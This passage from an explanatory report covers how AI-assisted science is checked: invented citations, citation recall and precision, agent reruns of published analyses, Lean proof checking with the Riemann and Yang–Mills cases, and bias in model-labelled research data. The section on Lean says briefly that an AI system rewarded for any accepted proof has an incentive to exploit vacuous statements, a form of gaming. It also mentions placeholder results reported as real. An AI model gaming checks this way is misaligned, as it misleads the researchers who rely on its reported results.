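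The best estimate for science as a whole comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references have always been impossible to find because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, and this share was roughly constant until late 2022. The researchers attributed the rise since then to language models, without judging whether each missing reference was invented. By August 2025 this rise had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central journal articles and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for the social sciences. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

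Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so the invented ones are easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions. They estimate that 85% of the invented references were still there, so journals evidently don't look up every reference.

Looking up references cost about four cents a paper in one large scan, according to Russinovich and colleagues. But because invented references are rare, most of the references a tool flags can be real. Suppose that three references in 1,000 are invented and that a tool wrongly flags one real reference in 100. Out of 10,000 references, the tool would flag at most 30 invented ones and about 100 real ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the literature on computing education, started from 464 suspicious references and could confirm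 only 30 as invented. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. When the study went back to the papers' source files, the rate fell to about 0.14%, and nearly all of the original figure came from an error in how the tool had extracted the references. An editor can use such a tool to decide which references to look up, but shouldn't reject a paper because of a flag alone.

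How often a model invents references depends heavily on the model, the field and whether it can search. *GhostCite* tested 13 models in 40 fields, and the models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they gave. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that letting a model retrieve documents reduces fabrication but doesn't end it.

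### References that don't support the sentence

*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* counts a citation as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. A database lookup is enough to check whether the source exists, but to check whether it supports the claim, someone has to open it and compare it with the sentence.

Researchers usually score this with two measures, which Liu, Zhang and Liang applied to AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023):

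citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose an AI research assistant writes a report with 20 factual statements and 24 citations. A reader opens every source and finds that 13 of the statements have full support and that 18 of the citations support the statement they accompany. Recall is 13/20, or 65%, and precision is 18/24, or 75%. Readers need both numbers because an assistant could reach perfect precision by citing one easily supported statement and leaving the other 19 uncited, or raise its recall by attaching ten sources to every sentence and leaving the reader to find the right one.

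Assistants with web search did poorly on such tests in 2025. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu et al., 2025) found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of "deep research" assistants, which search for longer and write full reports, measured citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system. Models have improved a great deal since then, so error rates may well be lower now.

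These studies also rely on a language model to judge whether a source supports a sentence, because nobody can read tens of thousands of sources. These models make mistakes, as does the commercial checker that Tiltack and colleagues mention. Even a fully supported sentence can be wrong, because its source can be wrong.

### What a rerun establishes

A rerun executes the code behind a published number again on the same data. If the same number comes out, the reader knows that these files produce it and that nobody typed it in by hand. This would catch the invented results that Bertran and colleagues found in their pilot runs. It might also catch placeholders left where real results should be. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists ten preprints and 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 (another machine-learning conference) that contain blank results or notes to replace the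 reported values with real measurements. One has a note that all its values are "simulated placeholder results". Shah adds that such notes don't prove that AI wrote the papers or that anyone meant to deceive.

A rerun also repeats every mistake in the code. Suppose count.py, the script behind Okafor's figure of 31%, counts blank labels as hostile, and her file has 40 blanks. Every rerun will report 620 hostile speeches, although the model labeled only 580 (29%) as hostile. Running the script on ten made-up labels, including a blank, with a known correct total would expose the error in a minute.

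AI agents can now do most reruns. CORE-Bench, which Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data, and in the hardest version must install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. The best agent in 2024 completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. The automatic grader had scored it at 78%, but a manual review found that the grader had marked correct answers wrong.

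Rewriting the code from the paper's description is harder than rerunning the original code, but it is a better test because mistakes in the original don't carry over. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests agents on this using 20 machine-learning papers, with 8,316 separately graded requirements. The best agent scored 21% at the benchmark's release in April 2025, but models have advanced several generations since then.

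### Reanalysing 180 published studies

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tests an intermediate case in which the agent gets the data but not the code. The researchers chose 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science, published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 received the paper, a data set and a one-sentence claim, such as that one condition increases an outcome more than another. The agent wrote and ran its own analysis. The researchers repeated this five times, averaged the estimates and took the majority verdict.

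They compared effects using Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. If the published d was 0.40, the strict test required the agents' average d to be between 0.35 and 0.45, and the looser one between 0.20 and 0.60. For 11 of the studies, none of the five runs gave a usable estimate. The first row of the table covers the other 169.

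| Who reanalysed the data | Same conclusion | d within 0.05 | d within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 34% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1, an open-weight model | 83% | 31% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, on 82 studies that people had also reanalysed | 95% | 40% | 65% |
| People, on the same 82 studies | 83% | 28% | 66% |

The agents did better on the 82 studies mainly because the original data were available for most of them. For some of the others, the researchers had only data that a later team collected to test the same claim.

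The 80% figure doesn't show how often an agent would catch a false finding. The claims came from the papers' own findings, so a program that always answered "supported" would have matched nearly all of them. The agents could also read the published results, although their instructions told them to compute their own, and the models may have seen the papers in training. Holtdirk and colleagues looked for copying in the agents' reasoning and found no sign of it, but they accept that subtler effects are possible. The comparison with human analysts doesn't show who did better, because the humans were free to choose a different defensible method.

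When the researchers removed the methods section from the papers, the agents still came within 0.05 of the published effect in 24% of studies, and they did so in 22% when given only the abstract. If the agents had been following the published method closely, they should have done much worse without it. They seem instead to have chosen a reasonable analysis based on the claim and the columns of the data file. This makes the exercise more a test of robustness than of replicability, and a mismatch doesn't mean that the original study was wrong.

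Some failures were plain errors. Of 6,300 runs across all models and conditions, 20 gave an absurdly large d, above 10. In nine of these, the agent had run a rank-based test and reported its result, 15, as if it were a different statistic, which produced a d of about 40,000 from five observations. The researchers caught these errors because they had planned to review all extreme values by hand. A similar mistake that produced a d of 0.3 would be much harder to notice.

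The method is still attractive as a first screen. Each run could cost at most $5, while the human project used for comparison needed 507 analysts over several years for 100 studies. A journal could run the agents on every submission and have a person look into the mismatches. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors might then write papers to pass the screen.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof needs no data, so a program can check all of it. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks each proof against its statement. This is a complete theorem:

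```
theorem combine (P Q : Prop) (a : P) (b : P → Q) : Q := b a
```

In words, if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. P and Q stand for any two propositions, a is a proof of P, and b is a proof that P implies Q. Lean treats b as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The conclusion, Q, comes just before `:=`, and the proof comes after it as `b a`, which means "apply b to a".

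The kernel looks up b and finds that it turns a proof of P into a proof of Q. It then looks up a, which is a proof of P, so b a is a proof of Q. This matches the theorem's conclusion, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the proof were only "a", the kernel would reject it, because a proves P and the theorem's conclusion is Q. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps, and the kernel applies the same few rules to all of them.

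The result of the kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on whether the model would write it again. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes the check establishes its statement even if nobody reads it. But the kernel is a program and can have bugs. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one that affected the soundness of the kernel's checks. For important results, people therefore run several checkers written by different programmers.

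The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. The release consisted of a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable version of the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how, within a day and without any journal or referee, dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers, several independent checkers accepted it, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it.

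Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, also reports that Lean helped expose a flaw in one of his own proofs. He had submitted a paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the proof very unlikely to be right and suggested that he write it in Lean. Most of the argument passed, but for the last step Fukui had to state separately a claim that the paper had skipped over, and he then saw that he had never proved it. The paper had shown that certain polynomials weren't squares of other polynomials, but the proof required that their values never be square numbers. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Lean had accepted the theorem on condition that the missing claim was true, rather than pointing to an error as a referee might, and this left Fukui with one precise statement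 to prove.

### Assumptions and statements

A Lean author who can't yet prove something can write "sorry" in place of the proof and carry on, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes. This is useful in unfinished work, but it means that a file can compile while a central step is missing. Readers can check for this with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A "sorry" anywhere in the chain would appear as an extra axiom. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) reports only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic for its main results.

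It is much harder to tell whether the statement means what its author says it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly adds the conditions that the number is greater than 10 and less than 4. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true, and the kernel will accept a very short proof. An AI system rewarded for any accepted proof has an incentive to find such mistakes.

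The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis nearly had a problem of this kind. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library gave it one there that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been zero, an early version of the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Before Alpöge's proof existed, mathematicians noticed this, proved that the value was about −0.98, and later excluded the point from the statement. When the proof appeared, others only had to confirm that it proved the library's existing statement, and Fukui argues that the people who wrote that statement were the proof's real referees.

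If the statement is as new as the proof, a person has to check the definitions. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a result about quantum computing in which AI agents wrote all the code. The researchers and one of the original theorem's authors then traced every definition in the main statement back to Lean's basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions and hidden conditions.

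Xena reports that around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but that in many cases nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs. The code is still worth having, since the three papers retracted by mid-November because of a sign error all lacked it.

### Yang–Mills and the invariant subspace problem

The hardest recent case is a Lean proof, presented by OpenAI in October 2026, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Physicists use the theory to describe the strong nuclear force. The Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", which is a separate claim. Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee, chaired by David Gross, to examine OpenAI's proof. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence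 of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say they were concentrating on whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. So the proof held, but checking the original theorem in the kernel wouldn't have been enough to show that. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, an omission no proof checker could have detected.

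The committee kept the material private while it worked, and many mathematicians objected. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the Lean version would come out first and the 1,147 pages of ordinary text later. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is valuable, because readers then get the result together with an account of what it establishes. But it has decided that a group shouldn't set such a policy for itself, and it now releases everything it receives, marked as unassessed. This seems better for proofs, since anyone can start checking at once and the committee can give its opinion later.

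The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article from Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Because the problem is short to state and every term in it has a standard definition, a reader can compare the formal statement with the original far more easily than for Yang–Mills.

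### Credit and understanding

People can still dispute who deserves credit for a valid proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The mathematician Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued directions derived from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied this, but according to The Next Web it later credited both men for concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority. Lean can't settle such a dispute, because the evidence would have to come from records of what the people and the agents had seen, including prompts and transcripts.

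The strongest objection to relying on checked proofs is that the real goal of mathematics is understanding, and solving problems is only a proxy for it. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners take this view in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that AI companies are harming mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark.

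Alpöge wrote that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the Riemann proof he released. Five days later, others had cut its 17 million lines of code to about 113,000, but nobody learns much from reading that much code. A 265-page guide for human readers reduces the central step to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Fukui calls this lack of understanding an "understanding debt". It matters, in his view, because a method can help with the next problem only if someone knows why it works.

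Tao and colleagues' objection doesn't weaken the check. A mathematician can now safely use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof without understanding why it is true. But knowing that the kernel accepted the proof is little help to someone who hopes to extend the method.

### Claims about the physical world

No program can check whether a drug works. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions because testing each one takes almost no effort. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only partial information.

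A positive experimental result is less conclusive than a checked proof. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and that an experiment detects 80% of real effects and gives a false positive for 5% of false hypotheses. The experiments will confirm 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so a confirmed hypothesis still has a 36% chance of being wrong. If a second laboratory independently repeats all 125 positive experiments, about 64 true hypotheses and two false ones will survive, and the chance of error falls to around 3%. This works only if the laboratories don't share a flaw, such as the same contaminated sample. The two rounds take 1,125 experiments, while a proof checker can give a definite answer in one run.

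Laboratories have nevertheless confirmed several findings from AI systems. In one of the best-known cases, José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, and wanted to know how the same pieces turned up in very different species. Their experiments showed that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Before publishing this, the group put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several cooperating agents. As Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025), the system took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis was the one the laboratory had already confirmed.

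The experiments were finished before the AI system gave its answer, so the answer could not have influenced them. This makes them unusually good evidence that the hypothesis is true. They are weaker evidence that the system discovered it, because the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The remaining step, that tails from different viruses would let the DNA enter different species, was a real inference but a much smaller one than the story of a two-day discovery suggests.

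## Using language models to label and measure research data

Labelling texts is the most common scientific use of language models, and no program can check whether a label is right. A social scientist might have a model label thousands of speeches, tweets or survey answers as hostile or not, then use the labels in a regression as if they were measurements. The published paper reports a coefficient with a margin of error, which normally accounts for randomness in sampling the texts but not for the randomness and choices involved in labelling them.

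*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested or gave advice on using language models to label data. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 did not address how to validate the model's labels.

### How labelling errors become a finding

Suppose Okafor wants to know whether one party's speeches are more hostile than the other's. She has 1,000 speeches from each party. Trained readers would call 260 from each party hostile, so the parties don't differ. Her model correctly flags 90% of the hostile speeches from both parties. But party names also affect its labels, and it wrongly flags 5% of Party A's non-hostile speeches and 15% of Party B's.

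| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile speeches, according to readers | 260 | 260 |
| Hostile speeches that the model catches | 234 | 234 |
| Harmless speeches that the model flags | 37 | 111 |
| Total the model labels hostile | 271 | 345 |

The model labels 90% of the speeches correctly, and its overall estimate that 31% are hostile looks reasonable. Yet the regression gives a highly statistically significant gap of 7.4 percentage points between the parties (standard error 2.1), when the true gap is zero.

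If the model made errors at the same rate for both parties, it wouldn't create a gap, but it would shrink any real one. A model that misses 10% of hostile speeches and flags 10% of harmless ones turns a real gap of 10 points into one of 8, because the gap is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1. So you can't tell from an accuracy figure whether a coefficient is biased. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same is true in research on business strategy, where errors that correlate with a variable in the regression bias the estimate, whatever the average accuracy. In the paper's demonstrations, minor choices of prompt wording or model shifted outcomes by 12 to 85 percentage points.

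### Labelling the same texts again

*Replication for Language Models* (2024), by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, is the best-known statement of the problem. They had language models and crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) label the same material repeatedly over six months. The models were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers, but their labels generally varied more from run to run, enough to change regression estimates and their statistical significance. Some of the work could not be rerun. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling concluded that results from closed models are not replicable and depend on the particular tool used.

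The exception was an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own computer. Its labels varied less than the crowdworkers'. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera infer that the problem may lie more with closed models than with language models in general. They also call the comparison lopsided because it compared several models with a single pool of crowdworkers. A fairer test would use several pools, or three new research assistants each month, and nobody knows how stable the human labels would be then. This objection is fair for differences between models, but it doesn't explain why a single closed model's labels varied so much from month to month.

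Labels from an open-weight model can still be hard to reproduce when someone else runs the model. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosting companies. They had eight models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within a single host, which is consistent with changing batch sizes altering the arithmetic. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature 0, every sentence got the same label each time.

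Timoneda and Vallejo Vera hold that a replication should recover the same distribution of results. They propose that the original researchers run the labelling several times and report the average and spread of its accuracy. A replication succeeds if its average falls within a preset margin of the original, such as two standard deviations. They want similar margins for how many texts change label between runs and for the regression coefficient. The coefficient needs its own test because accuracy can stay constant while the model makes different mistakes each time, and a few changed labels on influential texts can move the estimate. A margin in standard deviations makes noisier original results easier to replicate, so the spread also has to be small enough for the research question.

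In one test, three runs of the open-weight model Gemma 4 on political advertisements gave nearly identical but poor F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. F1 measures accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

### Rewording the prompt or changing the model

Changing the design of a labeling task usually changes a model's labels more than rerunning the same task does. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task and three runs of each. Median agreement was 0.91 between runs of the same version and 0.76 between different versions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The estimated share of tweets in a category varied by up to 5.7 percentage points across the 12 versions, compared with up to 3.3 points for human coders across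 five versions. The real difference between models and people may be smaller, because testing more versions makes an extreme result more likely.

Because the estimated shares depended on the choice of model and task version, their variance was 77 times as large as sampling alone would produce for offensive language, and 111 times as large for hate speech. A margin of error that accounted for these choices would be about nine to eleven times as wide as the usual one. Labelling more tweets wouldn't help much, because a larger sample reduces only the sampling variance. The researchers also couldn't rely on the models' stated confidence, which predicted whether a model would repeat its label better than it predicted whether people would agree with that label.

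In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) proposed a score for how consistent labels remain when the prompt changes. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compares the labels from pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, much as researchers compare two human coders, and finds significant disagreement on tasks that require interpretation. Krakowska, Rauner, Schoonvelde and co-authors tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks, and no model or prompt style was best on all of them. Researchers therefore can't avoid this sensitivity to prompts by adopting one recommended set-up.

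These differences affect published conclusions. Economists ask language models to rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then use the ratings to estimate AI's effect on jobs. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compared ratings from three leading models given the same scoring instructions and tasks. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest. In one county-level analysis, the estimated effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and not significant with another's. The positive estimate may still be compatible with a small negative effect, so the reversal is weaker than the change of sign suggests.

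Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a clearer reversal in a set of about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress, which people had labelled as civil or uncivil. They regressed incivility on party, chamber and gender. With the human labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning that their tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats'. They repeated the regression with labels from ten combinations of model and prompt. All ten coefficients were positive, and eight were statistically significant, so comparing results across the ten combinations would not have revealed that the sign was wrong.

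The models agreed because they made many of the same mistakes. Among the five best combinations, when at least one of a pair mislabelled a tweet, both did so 52% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if their errors were independent. All five mislabelled the same 298 tweets, so a majority vote would have kept those errors. In two other data sets, on foreign threats in news articles and on negative campaign advertising, the choice of model mostly changed the size of the effect, and the best model produced an estimate close to the one from human labels.

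### How often the conclusion is wrong

Baumann and colleagues estimated how common such errors are, using 37 labelling tasks from 21 published data sets. They had 18 models label the texts at temperature 0, with five to seven prompts per task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and counted the model's result as wrong if the two regressions led to different conclusions at the 5% significance level.

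| Source of the labels | False difference found | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The table gives false differences as a share of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two kinds of error as a share of those where they did. The overall figure weights the two sets of hypotheses equally. Random labels, which contain no information, produced a false difference only 8% of the time, so GPT-4o's 26% can't come from random noise alone. Its mistakes must often have been more common in one of the groups being compared, as in Okafor's example. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size was off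 by 40% on average.

The 31% could be too high or too low for a researcher working today. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should make fewer labelling errors, although the wrong signs in the Congress data came partly from versions of GPT-5.5. The test also treats p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 as opposite conclusions, when they are nearly the same result. Error rates approached 70% near the 5% threshold, so this explains some of the errors, but many occurred far from the threshold. The 31% could be too low because Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than they are in practice.

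A researcher who wanted a particular result could have chosen among the tested models and prompts to produce a false statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real difference, and to reverse 68% of the real differences. With only the seven best models, the researcher could still have produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses that had none. Registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them makes this much harder.

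Better models reduce accidental errors, but with diminishing returns. Moving from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion cut the overall error by about 14 points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only five more. Even highly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions, as they did half the time in one task with an F1 score of 0.93. Baumann and colleagues report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, but wording could still matter. Their analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and they recorded whether a prompt was detailed or included examples, not how it was worded.

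The task matters more, with error rates ranging from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. Model labels also seem to be good enough for some uses. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (2026), Baranski, Cooper and Lee used data from three published articles and had models code the messages that participants sent each other. The results met a standard of reliability that the researchers had proposed themselves.

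### Stable answers that are wrong

A model that gives the same answer ten times can seem trustworthy. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) tested whether such consistency is a sign of accuracy, using a task with a known correct answer. She gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics comparing gene activity in lung tumours and lymph nodes. In one prompt, she asked for every gene with an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and up to 0.10, and 35 genes qualified. She scored each list by dividing the number of genes it shared with the correct list by the number of distinct genes across both lists.

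Over ten runs at temperature 0, each model typically returned identical lists. But GPT-5.2 scored 0.47 against the correct list, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0. Gemini's list included all 35 correct genes, so its score means that it also included about 90 incorrect ones. On another prompt, Claude returned 20 names per run that weren't in the table. Comparing the names with the table would have revealed the error, while repeating the prompt would only have produced more invented names.

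The study used a single data set, and some of its other comparisons are weaker. In one ranking task, the prompt told the models to weigh the size of each effect as well as its p-value, but the reference list ranked genes by p-value alone, so a model could follow the instructions and still score badly. The 35-gene task doesn't have this problem, although a researcher should do it with a line of code rather than a language model.

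### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

Researchers can remove the bias if people label a random sample of the texts. Egami and colleagues set out the method, called design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The model labels every text, people label the sample, and each text gets a corrected value:

ỹᵢ = mᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (hᵢ − mᵢ)

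Here mᵢ is the model's label for text i and hᵢ is the human label, each 1 or 0. Rᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that the text would enter the sample.

Suppose π is 0.05 and the model wrongly gives a text the label 1. If the text isn't in the sample, its corrected value stays at 1. If it is, the value becomes 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. That is absurd as a label, but the average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the human label. The same thing happens for every text, because Rᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ:

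average of ỹᵢ = mᵢ + (πᵢ / πᵢ) × (hᵢ − mᵢ) = hᵢ

The model's label cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the model's labels are. The researcher then runs the regression with the corrected values, instead of the labels, as the outcome.

For a simple share, the correction amounts to adding the average error found in the sample. Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts as positive, and people label 500 of them at random. In 8% of the 500 the model says positive and the person says negative, and in 2% it is the other way round. The corrected share is

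30% − 8% + 2% = 24%

The uncertainty comes mainly from the sample. The difference h − m is −1 for 8% of texts, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error is √(0.0964 / 500), or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 27%. Without the correction, the researcher would have reported 30% with a standard error of only 0.5 points.

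The 500 human labels alone would also give about 24%, but with a standard error of 1.9 points. Without the model, people would have to label about 950 texts to reach a standard error of 1.4 points, so the model's 10,000 labels save people from labeling about 450 more texts.

The correction also works for Okafor's comparison. Suppose readers label 200 random speeches from each party. In Party A's sample, they find five hostile speeches that the model missed and seven harmless ones that it flagged. In Party B's sample, they find five that it missed and 22 that it wrongly flagged. The correction lowers Party A's share of hostile speeches from 27.1% to 26.1% and Party B's from 34.5% to 26.0%, so the 7.4-point gap between the parties disappears.

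### What the correction costs and when it fails

Okafor's corrected gap has a standard error of about three points, so she would miss a real gap of five points more than half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found this trade-off on a large scale, where design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

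They also report that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. This result is less impressive than it sounds because a test on 100 texts rarely finds any effect, real or false, and random labels produced slightly fewer false positives.

A bad enough model makes the corrected estimate less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. In the example with 10,000 texts, the human labels have a variance of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.18, well above the 0.096 for the model's errors. If the model produced 12% false positives and 12% false negatives, its errors would have a variance of 0.24, and the researcher would get a narrower interval by discarding its labels. This happened in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's results for the tweets from Congress. The table gives the width of the 95% interval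 for the party coefficient when people label 10% of the tweets.

| Labels used | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels and the worst model, corrected | 0.46 |
| Human labels and the best model, corrected | 0.30 |
| Human labels alone | 0.25 |
| Human labels for every tweet | 0.08 |

Their remedy is to combine the labels of three open-weight models, using weights learned from the human labels, before applying the correction. Researchers then don't have to guess which model is best. Combining the labels narrowed the interval, but only to about the width that the human labels gave alone, so the models still contributed almost nothing on these tweets. RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model that outputs a label instead of writing text, did better. It gave nearly the right party coefficient without any correction, but only after training on most of the human labels, so it saved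 much less human work.

The guarantee also depends on how the researcher chose the sample. If Okafor labels the most recent speeches, or the easiest to judge, the model's errors on them may not represent its errors on the rest. She can include more of the difficult speeches, as long as she draws them at random with known probabilities and every speech has some chance of selection. Rare categories are a problem even in a proper sample. If 1% of texts are positive, a sample of 500 will contain only about five positive texts.

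The method treats the human labels as correct, but they also contain errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used machine learning test sets that found at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Random errors by Okafor's readers would do limited harm, but if the readers also judge Party B more harshly, the correction will preserve their bias. She should therefore remove the party names before they read the speeches.

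### What a paper should report

Higton and colleagues recommend publishing the raw responses and all available metadata, along with the usual record of model, version, prompt and settings. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) want psychologists to prefer open models and to standardise what they report. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also recommend publishing the codebook, the instructions written for human coders. Researchers rarely copy it into the prompt word for word, and readers should be able to see what changed.

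Advice differs on how fully to report failed attempts. Baumann and colleagues want researchers to document every combination of model and prompt they tested. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider this unrealistic for prompts and instead ask for the final prompt in full, the number of runs, and a summary of the variants tried and their effects. A workable rule would be to summarise early prompt drafts but report the coefficient for every set of labels the researcher entered in the regression.

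The paper should also say how the researcher drew the hand-labelled sample, who labelled it and how often they agreed. It should give the model's error rates separately for each group in the regression, with the estimates before and after correction. Okafor's paper could report most of this in a few lines. It would state that the model labelled 27.1% of Party A's speeches and 34.5% of Party B's as hostile, and that readers who couldn't see the party names labelled 200 random speeches from each party. It would add that the model had wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless speeches from Party A and 15% of those from Party B. After correction, the gap between the parties was −0.1 points, with a standard error of about three points.

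## AI agents that carry out a whole data analysis

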